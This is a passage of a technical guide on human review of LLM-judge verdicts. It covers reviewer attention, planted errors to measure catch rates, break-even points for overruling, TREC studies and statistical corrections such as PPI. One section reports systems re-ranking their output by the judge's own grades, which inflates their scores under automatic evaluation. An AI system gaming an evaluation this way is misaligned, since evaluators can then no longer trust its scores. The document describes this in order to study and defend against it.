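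When workers rated translation quality on a 100-point scale, their scores were biased towards the score they had just given. The effect was weak among good workers (β₁ = 0.03) and faded over a batch of 100 items, perhaps as they got used to the scale. It was much stronger among workers who had failed the quality checks (β₁ = 0.19).

Even a weak influence from the previous item's score can matter for individual items. Translations that followed a highly rated one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a poorly rated one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced this gap only to 0.12, because they had all seen the items in the same order. Adding reviewers therefore doesn't remove the effect unless each sees the items in a different order.

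The effect doesn't appear everywhere. When workers rated news headlines for emotions, Mathur and colleagues found no significant effect among the more accurate workers, possibly because they gave six other ratings between consecutive ratings of the same emotion. Mathur and colleagues also left open whether experts are affected. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues also found that annotators' judgments change with the order of the items.

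### How a judge changes the work

Improving a judge can make each remaining error harder to notice, partly because reviewers see errors less often. In the earlier batch of 1,000 answers, where the judge was wrong on 6%, a reviewer checking every verdict would see an average of about 16 correct verdicts for every wrong one. If the judge were wrong on only 1%, there would be 99. The remaining errors would probably also be subtler, since a better judge no longer makes the obvious ones.

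A better judge will usually still leave fewer errors in total. At the miss rates from the 2005 experiment, people checking 1,000 images would miss 35 of 500 targets when targets were common, but only three of ten when they were rare. However, a team that relies on an outdated catch rate may underestimate how many errors remain. Suppose that reviewers caught 70% of the old judge's errors. The new judge makes 20 errors, and the reviewers catch ten. A team that still assumes a 70% catch rate will estimate that the judge made about 14 errors and that four remain, when ten do.

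Escalation sends reviewers fewer items, and errors are common among them, as they were among the pairs that JEV escalated, so rarity should be less of a problem. But the items are harder, and a reviewer who could check 40 ordinary verdicts an hour may manage only 15 of these. A team that keeps the old quota will put reviewers under the kind of time pressure under which airport screeners missed more threats.

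Blind review also changes how often reviewers find what they are looking for. In the invented batch, someone checking verdicts is looking for the 6% that are wrong, while someone labelling answers blind is looking for the 22% that are bad. Blind review offers less protection when the system under evaluation almost never fails, because bad answers are then rare too.

Some tools let reviewers sort the queue by the judge's score, which adds a sequence effect. In a sorted queue, almost every low-scored answer follows another low-scored answer. If reviewers' ratings drift towards the previous one, as in the translation study, their scores will move closer to the judge's at both ends of the scale, and they will seem to confirm the judge more than they would in a random order. Sorting can also reveal the verdict in a review that is meant to be blind, since anyone who has just read 20 poor answers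 can guess how the judge scored the next one. Sorting by confidence is also a problem, because it puts the verdicts least likely to be wrong into one long, monotonous run.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

To find out whether reviewers are still paying attention, a team can add errors of its own to the queue. Airports already do this with the fake threats that Buser and colleagues used to measure detection. Dietz and colleagues, who suggested deliberately wrong labels as a test for rubber-stamping, would flip labels at random or choose them to mislead, and would reward assessors who find the errors. They describe the check only in outline, but a team could carry it out as follows:

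1. Choose items whose correct verdict is well established, for instance because several blind reviewers agreed on it.
2. Replace the correct verdict with a wrong one. If reviewers see a rationale, write a new one that supports the wrong verdict, because otherwise the mismatch will give the error away.
3. Place these items at random points in the queue, in the same format as the rest. Tell reviewers that the queue contains planted errors, but not which items they are.
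4. Count how many planted errors the reviewers overrule. Add some items with verdicts known to be correct and count how many of those they overrule too, since someone who overruled everything would catch every planted error.
5. Remove the planted verdicts before computing any results.

Suppose that reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors. The estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%. If the reviewers also correctly overruled 30 real verdicts, then

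wrong verdicts ≈ 30 / 0.60 = 50,

and about 20 of them remain. Only correct overrules count here, so somebody must check the reviewers' corrections first.

Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of how many errors remain, from about 8 to about 47. With 60 of 100 planted errors caught, the interval for the catch rate would narrow to about 50% to 69%, leaving between 13 and 30 errors.

The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Randomly flipped verdicts are probably easier to spot, because many will contradict an obviously good or bad answer. If reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors but only 40% of the real ones, the judge made 75 errors and 45 remain, more than twice the estimate. Biases that the reviewer shares with the judge widen this gap. For example, if both prefer padded answers, the reviewer will tend to miss the errors this preference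 causes, and random flips will seldom produce errors of that kind.

A team can make planted errors more realistic by reusing mistakes that a blind audit found in the same judge's earlier verdicts. These are still likely to be somewhat too easy to spot, because at least one person has already noticed them.

Planting errors can also change how people search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a rare T or O among similar shapes. In one experiment, adding 50 displays with planted targets to 150 ordinary ones raised detection of the real targets from 68.7% to 74.4%. But in another, where the researchers planted only one of the two letters, detection of the other did not improve. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling whichever letter the researchers had planted more often.

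A team that plants only factual errors may train reviewers to find those errors while they still miss unsafe advice. The measured catch rate would then overstate how often reviewers catch the kinds of error that the team never planted. It is better to plant several kinds and report a catch rate for each.

The experiment planted targets in a quarter of all displays, a rate few teams could match. Adding 20 planted errors to 1,000 verdicts of which 50 are wrong raises the share of errors only from 5% to about 7%. At that level, planting errors is useful mainly for measuring how well reviewers catch them.

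Becker and colleagues recommend telling people immediately when they miss a planted target. Feedback given only on planted errors reminds reviewers that errors exist. The finding that feedback makes people more reluctant to report rare targets concerned feedback on every item, which mostly confirms that there was nothing to find.

Rewards may help too, although *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that a target's frequency influenced performance more than its reward did. A team that rewards reviewers for catching wrong verdicts should also penalise them for overruling correct ones, or they will have a reason to overrule whenever they are in doubt.

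### Breaks, shuffled queues and rotation

Breaks make people feel better, but there is little evidence that they improve accuracy. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) gave one group of airport screeners a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of a simulated task and had another group work for an hour without stopping. Neither group's performance declined, though the group without breaks reported more distress. In *Take a break*, a pause during a two-hour session reduced radiologists' fatigue without significantly changing their accuracy.

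Annotation projects often set strict limits. The annotators for *BanglaMemeX* (2026), a dataset of Bangla memes, took a break of 10 to 15 minutes after every 45 to 50 minutes of work and labelled at most about 40 to 50 memes a day. The team based the daily cap on the annotators' own reports of when their attention flagged. Those reports are a reasonable starting point, but a team can test whether accuracy falls at the same point by planting errors. Until it has such data, it can keep sessions under two hours, as in the best schedule for exam raters, and let reviewers stop earlier.

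Breaks and shorter sessions don't make the judge's errors less rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and others to reduce misses of rare targets, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having them work in pairs. Detection improved only with short periods in which targets were frequent and people received feedback, and these also increased false alarms.

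Shuffling the queue takes little effort and has a clearer justification. Mathur and colleagues recommend a separate random order for each worker, so that the influence of the previous item averages out instead of biasing everyone in the same way. Different orders also stop two reviewers from reaching the same item when both are tired. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the trial that supplied the English mammography data, was based on this reasoning. Reversing the order for the second expert had no effect in short sessions, so a team should expect shuffling to reduce sequence effects more than fatigue. Even with shuffling, the previous item still has some influence on each verdict, which matters if the team uses those verdicts for training or error analysis.

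Repeated items measure a reviewer's consistency. If a reviewer passes an answer in the morning and fails the same answer in the afternoon, at least one of the decisions should be rechecked. But a reviewer who approves everything is perfectly consistent, so repeats can't replace planted errors. The translation study used both: each batch of 100 included ten repeated translations and ten deliberately damaged ones. To count as good, workers had to give similar scores to the repeats and clearly lower scores to the damaged versions.

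Rotation can mean moving reviewers to another task after a set time, as European airports do with security screeners after 20 minutes. The field study by Buser and colleagues suggests that this limit is stricter than necessary, at least when the workload is moderate, and they propose 30 to 40 minutes.

Rotating reviewers among the systems under evaluation may be more useful. In that field study, differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as session length, workload, time of day and date combined. If one reviewer handles all of system A's verdicts and another handles all of system B's, a difference in the reviewers' catch rates can look like a difference between the systems. Assigning items to reviewers at random prevents this, and planting errors in everyone's queue shows which reviewers need help.

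## When overruling the judge improves the verdicts

Even a careful reviewer can make a set of verdicts less accurate. Overruling the judge improves the verdicts only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce, and a good judge makes far more correct verdicts than wrong ones, so there are few errors to correct and many chances to introduce new ones. Whether review helps therefore depends on the judge's accuracy as well as the reviewer's skill.

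### The break-even point

For pass-or-fail verdicts, three rates settle the matter. Let a be the judge's accuracy, c the catch rate and f the false-overrule rate. After review, the correct verdicts are those the judge got right and the reviewer left alone, a(1 − f), plus those the judge got wrong and the reviewer reversed, (1 − a)c:

final accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Subtracting a gives the change that review makes, c(1 − a) − fa. Review helps only if c(1 − a) > fa, or equivalently if

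a < c / (c + f).

Suppose a reviewer catches half of the judge's errors and wrongly overrules 5% of its correct verdicts. The table shows what happens to 1,000 verdicts:

| Judge's accuracy | Errors repaired | Errors created | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 40 | 86.0% |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 90.5% |
| 95% | 25 | 47.5 | 92.75% |
| 97% | 15 | 48.5 | 93.65% |

This reviewer breaks even with a judge that is right 90.9% of the time. To improve on a judge that is right 97% of the time, a reviewer with the same catch rate would have to overrule less than about 1.5% of the correct verdicts. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, where people questioned GPT-3.5, the catch rate was 38% and people overruled 18% of the correct answers. Those rates put the break-even point at about 68%, below the model's accuracy of 75%.

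Put more simply, review improves pass-or-fail verdicts if more than half of the overrules are correct. A team can check this by re-examining a sample of overruled verdicts, without estimating a, c or f.

Whether overruling the judge helps may differ between passes and fails. In the earlier batch of 1,000 answers, the judge was right on 95% of its 800 passes and 90% of its 200 fails. If the same reviewer checked everything, they would correct ten errors among the fails and introduce nine, but correct 20 among the passes and introduce 38. The total would rise from 60 errors to 77. Reviewing the passes might still be worthwhile if passing a dangerous answer is ten times as harmful as failing a safe one, because it would remove 20 false passes while adding 38 false fails.

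With more than two possible labels, c should count only changes to the right label, since a reviewer can replace one wrong label with another.

### Four levels of human involvement at TREC 2024

TREC is an annual evaluation campaign for search technology, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2024 it tried several ways of combining human assessors with an LLM judge. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) analysed the results for 77 runs from 19 teams in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*. A run is one system's ranked lists of passages for a set of queries, or "topics" in TREC's terms. The judge, UMBRELA, was GPT-4o prompted to grade each passage from 0 (unrelated to the query) to 3 (dedicated to it).

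There were four conditions:

- *Fully manual.* Assessors graded the passages without any help from the judge, on 27 topics.
- *Manual with filtering.* The judge removed the passages it graded 0. Assessors graded the rest without seeing its labels, on 29 topics.
- *Manual with post-editing.* The judge removed the same kind of passage, but assessors saw the rest grouped by its grades and could change them, on 30 topics.
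- *Fully automatic.* The judge's labels stood unchanged, on all 301 topics.

Filtering cut the number of passages that assessors had to read by about 40%.

To compare two rankings of the systems, Upadhyay and colleagues used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.89 means that the rankings disagree on about 5.5% of pairs. They scored the systems with nDCG, which gives more credit for relevant passages near the top of the list, and with recall, the share of relevant passages found. The number after each measure below is how many results it counts. The table shows how closely the judge's rankings matched those from each condition involving people, first with scores averaged over all topics and then topic by topic:

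| Judge compared with | nDCG@20: overall | Per topic | nDCG@100: overall | Per topic | Recall@100: overall | Per topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully manual | 0.890 | 0.553 | 0.944 | 0.767 | 0.929 | 0.829 |
| Filtering | 0.885 | 0.616 | 0.922 | 0.783 | 0.931 | 0.873 |
| Post-editing | 0.867 | 0.718 | 0.943 | 0.829 | 0.919 | 0.880 |

Overall correlations barely differ between the conditions, but per-topic correlations rise with the judge's involvement, from 0.553 to 0.718 on nDCG@20. Filtering makes some of this agreement automatic, because assessors cannot dispute a label on a passage they never see. The further rise with post-editing is consistent with anchoring, but assessors may also have accepted labels because they were correct, and some topics may have been easier to agree on.

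These figures measure closeness to the judge, so they can't show whether people improved its labels. To test that, Upadhyay and colleagues compared the rankings from filtering and post-editing with the fully manual ranking. Neither was noticeably closer to the manual ranking than the judge's own ranking was. The researchers concluded that adding people to the judge's process brought no obvious benefit to justify the cost.

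That conclusion concerns rankings of systems, and the design could have hidden a modest benefit even for rankings. Each condition used different topics, so a difference between two rankings could come from the topics as well as the method. The choice of topics matters a good deal. When the team used only a third of the fully manual topics, the average correlation with the judge on nDCG@20 fell from 0.890 to 0.768. No two assessors graded the same topic independently, so the study also has no measure of how closely one human ranking would match another.

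The design provides even less evidence about individual labels. No passage received both a post-edited label and an independent human one, so the catch rate and false-overrule rate cannot be calculated. Assessors made many changes, including moving 182 passages from the top grade to the one below and raising 75 from "related" to the top grade. A ranking can stay the same despite many such changes. Dietz and colleagues cite a study of conversational systems in which automatic and human scores ranked the systems identically, although their correlation on individual items ranged from 0.12 to 0.61.

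### When the systems use the judge too

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, disputed the case for full automation. They objected first that bad systems make a high correlation easy to achieve, because any sensible method ranks them last. Among the 20 best systems, the correlation between the judge's ranking and the human one was only 0.51, so the two rankings disagreed on the order of about a quarter of the pairs. A researcher who wants to show that a new system beats the best existing ones needs the top of the ranking to be correct.

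Developers can also build the judge into their systems, as one team did deliberately. The team pooled the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them and ranked them largely by those grades. The resulting run came fifth under the automatic labels and 28th under the human ones.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated everyone doing something similar. They re-sorted every system's results by UMBRELA's grades and evaluated the new lists with both UMBRELA's labels and human labels.

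| Systems compared | Correlation before re-ranking | After re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

The drop among the top 20 is small because the correlation was already low. Among the top five, the correlation fell to −0.40, though this is based on only ten pairs of systems. The judge's labels also badly inflated the scores. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with the judge's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human ones.

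The simulation is an extreme case, since every system was evaluated with exactly the labels it had used. But re-ranking also improved the systems' scores under human labels, so developers have good reason to do it even if they don't want to game the evaluation. Once they do, the judge's labels no longer distinguish the best systems, and a team needs human labels made independently of the judge.

Clarke and Dietz did not test filtering or post-editing in this way. Both would probably have part of the same problem, because in filtering the judge alone decides which passages to drop, and in post-editing the labels tend to stay close to the judge's grades. People are therefore likely to help most by doing blind labelling of results from the leading systems.

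In 2025, TREC repeated the comparison with longer queries and newer judges, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) again found that automatic and human labels ranked the systems similarly overall but less similarly on individual queries. The evaluation covered 22 queries. Teams also submitted their own automatic relevance labels, and the best of these matched the human labels only 30% to 34% of the time on a five-point scale.

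The 2025 track provides some evidence that human involvement helps. A model scored written answers by listing the facts a good answer should contain and checking which answers included them. On the share of essential facts included, fully automated scores agreed least with fully manual ones. Agreement improved when people supplied the relevance labels, and was highest when they also edited the list of facts. However, some of this agreement is built in, because the fully manual scores used the same edited list. On another measure, how many parts of the query an answer covered, the ranking of systems matched the manual ranking less well when people also edited the list than when they only supplied relevance labels.

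Agreement on rankings also varies between tasks. In a separate TREC 2025 track on helping readers assess the trustworthiness of news, the correlation between automatic and human rankings was 0.678 for one set of 33 runs and 0.872 for another set of 26, according to *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026).

### How people and a model beat either alone

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured whether human involvement made verdicts more accurate. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences was factually accurate. The sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. To establish the correct verdicts, three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and their majority label counted as correct.

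The judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs. The final verdict was the most common one, and the confidence was the share of runs that agreed with it.

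This judge was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Paid online participants working without its help were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. Replacing all the judge's verdicts with their labels would therefore have lowered accuracy.

The team then accepted the judge's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human majority otherwise. The human majority decided only 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. On these, the judge was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%, so using the human verdicts raised accuracy over the whole set to 89.3%. On the other 1,638 sentences, going by the published figures, the judge was right about 92% of the time and people about 82%.

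The combination beat both the judge alone and people alone because the judge's confidence identified sentences on which it did badly, and people's accuracy fell less on those sentences than the judge's did. Passing them to people would have achieved nothing if people had found them just as hard.

**Helping the reviewers.** The next question was whether a judge that did worse than people on the difficult sentences could still help with them. One group worked alone, and nine others each saw a different form of assistance. Most saw some combination of the judge's search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence. One group saw a "debate", with a case for each verdict. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 sentences, or the direction of the change from working alone where it was statistically significant:

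| What people saw | All 280 sentences | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | No significant change | 84% | Lower |
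| Verdict and confidence | No significant change | Higher | Lower |
| Verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict | No significant change | Higher | No significant change |
| Debate | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

Only search results with quotations significantly improved overall accuracy. This assistance saved people the work of finding evidence but left the conclusion to them. Adding the judge's reasoning and verdict helped more when the judge was right but also led people to accept more of its errors.

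If people's labels replaced the judge's, those who saw only the quotations would catch 64% of its errors and wrongly overrule about 21% of its correct verdicts. For people who also saw the reasoning and verdict, the figures imply rates of about 45% and 14%. Quotations alone are better when the judge is right 60% of the time. If those rates stayed the same, the fuller display would become better once the judge's accuracy passed about 74%, because protecting correct verdicts would then matter more. Jain and colleagues did find that some other forms of assistance beat quotations on sentences where the judge was more confident.

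The team next collected more ratings from people who saw search results and quotations. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and combining these labels with the judge's confident verdicts raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of that rise may have come from practice rather than quotations, because people who had taken part before could join this round. Practice alone had a large effect, and in a later round unassisted individuals were right 82.7% of the time across the full set, up from 75.1%. By then, quotations no longer helped, and showing people the full output with the verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

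Offering participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy did not significantly raise overall accuracy or stop them from following the judge's errors. The team chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences on which it reported the results, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new material. The judge is two years old, and people would outperform a better one on fewer sentences.

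*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, reviewed many experiments of this kind. As Jain and colleagues summarise it, people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations are more likely to succeed when people already outperform the AI, or when the AI does only part of the task. The factuality experiment met both conditions. Its judge was better than people overall, but the confidence threshold picked out sentences on which people were better, and the most useful assistance only searched for evidence. A team meets neither condition if its reviewers check every verdict of a strong judge with the verdict on the screen.

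### Who is right when they disagree

Calculating a catch rate requires knowing the right answers. Many pipelines treat the reviewer's label as the right answer, so every overrule counts as a success.

Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*. Assessors decided whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence in an AI-written answer. When they worked from scratch, 56% of their labels matched GPT-4o's. On a different set of topics, where they could see GPT-4o's labels, 72% matched. The team then sampled 537 disagreements from both conditions, and another person judged them from scratch.

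| Condition | Sided with GPT-4o | Sided with the first assessor | Agreed with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| GPT-4o's label shown | 52% | 37% | 11% |

Every disagreement in the second row is an overrule. By this person's standard, overruling made a label wrong more often than it made one right. If the sample is representative of all the overrules, post-editing lowered accuracy by about four percentage points.

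One person's opinion can't settle which labels were correct, and this person chose "full support" more readily than either GPT-4o or the first assessors. But some of the assessors' mistakes were clear. One assessor marked "no support" for a claim about a singer's relationship that the passage stated almost word for word. Others overlooked evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage, or seem to have relied on what they already knew about the subject. GPT-4o made different mistakes, such as ignoring the end of a sentence or giving partial credit to a passage that only shared the sentence's theme.

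A second LLM is a poor choice to settle such disputes. Llama 3.1 405B judged the same items and agreed much more with GPT-4o than with the assessors. In the from-scratch condition, its kappa was 0.60 against GPT-4o's labels and −0.20 against the assessors', compared with 0.29 and −0.03 for the independent person.

On matters of taste or degree, there may be no right answer, and a judge can look better than people for statistical reasons. In the software study by He and colleagues, six people rated how well commit messages explained a change. On the messages they disagreed about most, their agreement with each other was 0.40 (Krippendorff's alpha), while GPT-4's agreement with their median rating was 0.63. But the median is easier to match than one person's rating because it smooths out individual quirks. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, agreement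 rose to 0.57 and GPT-4's remaining lead was no longer statistically significant.

Selecting disputed items also gives the judge a misleading advantage over the human raters. An item counts as disputed because its raters gave different scores, so they necessarily agree poorly on it, but selection doesn't force an outsider to agree poorly with them. He and colleagues tested this on code summaries by treating one of the three human raters as the judge and using the other two's scores to identify disputed summaries. On those summaries, the human judge appeared to beat the other two raters by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 in the same test. Its lead therefore isn't evidence of better judgment, and He and colleagues recommend keeping human review for disputed items.

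### Adding a second blind reviewer

A team can guard against bad overrules through *adjudication*, in which a second reviewer labels each overruled item without seeing the judge's verdict or the first reviewer's label. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the overrule stands only if the second reviewer reaches the same result as the first.

Suppose two reviewers would each catch half of the judge's errors and wrongly overrule 5% of its correct verdicts, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a verdict changes only when both reject it, they correct 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the errors and wrongly overrule 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the correct verdicts.

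| Judge's accuracy | After one reviewer | With a second reviewer confirming |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86.0% | 84.8% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 92.3% |
| 97% | 93.65% | 97.5% |

Confirmation turns a harmful review of the 97% judge into a slightly helpful one. It also adds little work, because the first reviewer would overrule only about 64 of 1,000 verdicts. With the 80% judge, confirmation does more harm than good because it blocks too many necessary corrections.

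The gain depends on the reviewers making different mistakes. If the second reviewer confirmed 70% of the first one's correct overrules but also 40% of the false ones, review would lower the 97% judge's accuracy to 96.1%. Two people who both prefer long answers, or who misread the instructions in the same way, can easily make the same mistakes. A second reviewer with different training may therefore be more useful than another from the same team.

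The second reviewer should also receive some items on which the first reviewer and the judge agreed. Otherwise, the second reviewer could infer that the first reviewer had overruled the judge on every item in the queue. These items can also reveal errors that the first reviewer and the judge share.

On a scale with more than two labels, the second reviewer may agree with neither side, as happened in 11% to 18% of the disagreements that Thakur and colleagues sampled. The reviewers can resolve a misreading or an overlooked fact by discussing it. If both have read the item correctly and still disagree, the team should keep both labels and mark the item as disputed. When many disputes concern the same criterion, its wording probably needs revising.

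## Computing a result from accepted, overruled and discarded verdicts

After the reviewers finish, the team has to turn their decisions into a score for the system under evaluation. Even if the reviewers did their job well, a careless calculation can produce a score hardly more accurate than the judge's own.

Take a new invented example. A judge passes 800 of 1,000 answers, and nobody reviews them. The team also draws a separate random sample of 100 answers from the same source. The judge grades these, and reviewers label them blind:

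| | Reviewers: pass | Reviewers: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: pass** | 67 | 15 |
| **Judge: fail** | 3 | 15 |

The reviewers pass 70 answers and the judge passes 82. The judge passes nearly all the good answers but also half of the bad ones, so the 80% it reports for the batch is probably too high.

### Discarding disagreements

Dropping every item on which the judge and the reviewer disagree, to keep only the verdicts that seem reliable, can distort the pass rate. In the sample, this removes 18 answers and leaves 67 passes and 15 fails, for a pass rate of 82% (67/82), although the reviewers passed only 70%. It also removes the evidence of the judge's mistakes, so the judge and reviewers agree on every remaining answer.

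The pass rate rises because the deletions are lopsided. They remove 15 of the 30 bad answers but only three of the 70 good ones. Let θ be the true pass rate, q₁ the share of good answers that the judge passes (its *sensitivity*) and q₀ the share of bad answers that it fails (its *specificity*). After discarding, the pass rate is

θq₁ / (θq₁ + (1 − θ)q₀),

which equals θ only if the judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers. To find out whether it is, the team needs the disagreements it has thrown away.

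Some items should be discarded, for example because the question makes no sense. Reviewers should decide this from the item alone, before they see a verdict. They should record "invalid" as a third label and keep the row, because the unread batch also contains invalid items and the judge's 80% includes them. The team can then estimate the pass rate among valid answers by dividing the share of all answers that are valid and pass by the share that are valid. If these shares are 64% and 95%, the pass rate among valid answers is about 67%.

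Items on which reviewers disagree are still valid, and dropping them leaves a score that describes only the clear cases. Keeping only the contested items can also mislead by making the judge look better than people, as He and colleagues showed. A team can report the pass rate twice, counting the contested items first as passes and then as fails.

### Correcting only what people read

Suppose instead that the reviewers check 100 of the 1,000 answers and the team replaces the judge's verdicts with theirs. At the same error rates, they turn 15 passes into fails and three fails into passes. The batch now has 788 passes, or 78.8%, so checking a tenth of the answers removed a tenth of the bias.

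Unread verdicts need correcting even when the judge's agreement is high. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge with agreement r can misstate a pass rate by as much as 1 − r in either direction. With 82% agreement, the error could be up to 18 percentage points, and here it is about 12. If nothing else is known about the judge, its raw verdicts are certain to rank two systems correctly only when their true scores differ by more than 36 points.

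Dorner and colleagues also describe how an accurate judge can reverse a ranking. If a judge grades multiple-choice answers against its own, it marks a model wrong for correctly answering a question the judge gets wrong. Among models that get right everything the judge does and also some questions it gets wrong, the best model therefore scores lowest. They found a milder version of this in practice. Llama 3 70B, which answered 79% of the questions in the MMLU exam benchmark correctly, ranked the ten leading models of July 2024 badly out of order.

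Raw verdicts can also make a difference look statistically significant when none exists. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations in which, for numerical scores, the risk of such false findings was highest when the judge agreed almost perfectly with people, on many agreement measures. This is probably because a very consistent judge adds little noise, so even a small bias towards one system can look significant.

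### Correcting with the judge's error rates

To correct the unread answers, the team can work backwards from the judge's error rates. The judge passes a share q₁ of the good answers and a share 1 − q₀ of the bad ones, so the share it passes overall is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

This is the *Rogan–Gladen estimate*, which epidemiologists use to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the example, q₁ is 67/70 = 0.957 and q₀ is 15/30 = 0.50, so

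θ ≈ (0.80 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.957 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.457 ≈ 0.66.

The denominator, known as *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. Here J is 0.457, so a ten-point rise in the true pass rate raises the judge's pass rate by only 4.6 points, which makes systems look more alike than they are. The judge overrates systems whose true pass rate is below 92% and underrates those above it.

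Dividing by J restores the differences to their proper size but also increases the random error. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is about 0.082 for this estimate but 0.046 for the 100 human labels alone, so the team would have done better to ignore the judge.

That outcome is common. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) worked out when the Rogan–Gladen estimate is more precise than the same number of human labels on their own. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even in the most favourable case, when the true pass rate is one half. They tested seven recent judges using votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. None of the judges was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate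 enough on AlpacaEval, which is easier for the judge.

### Subtracting the average difference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) skips the error rates and asks only how far the judge's average is from the reviewers' average:

estimate = judge's pass rate in the batch − average of (judge's verdict − human label) in the sample.

If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the average difference is 0.82 − 0.70 = 0.12, and the estimate is 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68. The estimate is right on average however often the judge errs, and for whatever reason, as long as the sample is random and the human labels are sound.

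Its standard error has two sources. The 1,000 unread verdicts contribute 0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000 = 0.00016 to the variance. In the sample, the judge's verdict minus the human label is +1 on 15 answers, −1 on three and zero on the rest, which gives a variance of 0.18 − 0.12² = 0.166. Dividing this by the sample size of 100 gives a contribution of 0.00166. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the two contributions, or about 0.043.

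So 1,000 extra verdicts from the judge reduce the standard error only from 0.046 to 0.043, about as much as 16 more human labels would. The judge is wrong so often that its differences from the reviewers vary nearly as much as the reviewers' labels do (a variance of 0.166 against 0.21). Having the judge grade a million more answers would reduce the standard error only to 0.041.

With a poor enough predictor, the correction adds more noise than it removes. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, includes a test on deforestation data with a deliberately crude model. In that test, detecting an effect took 40 labels with PPI and 35 without it.

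A refinement called PPI++ lets the team trust the judge partially. It starts from the human pass rate in the sample and adjusts it by a fraction λ of the gap between the judge's pass rates in the batch and in the sample:

estimate = human pass rate in sample + λ × (judge's pass rate in batch − judge's pass rate in sample).

The most precise choice of λ grows with the correlation between verdicts and labels, and here it is about 0.59. All the estimates in the example fit this formula and differ only in how much they make of a two-point gap, because the judge passed 82% of the sample and 80% of the batch:

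| Method | Weight on the gap (λ) | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 0.70 | 0.046 | 0.61–0.79 |
| PPI++ | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.039 | 0.61–0.76 |
| PPI | 1 | 0.68 | 0.043 | 0.60–0.76 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.19 | 0.66 | 0.082 | 0.50–0.82 |

The judge's raw verdicts alone would give 0.80 with an interval of 0.78 to 0.82, the narrowest of all and almost certainly wrong.

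If the batch and the sample come from the same source, a gap of two points is probably chance. Rogan–Gladen more than doubles this gap as if it were real, so it is the least precise method. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this ordering always holds in large samples for pass-or-fail verdicts. PPI++ is at least as precise as PPI, and PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. In their simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI's. When the judge was right 60% of the time on both good and bad answers, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

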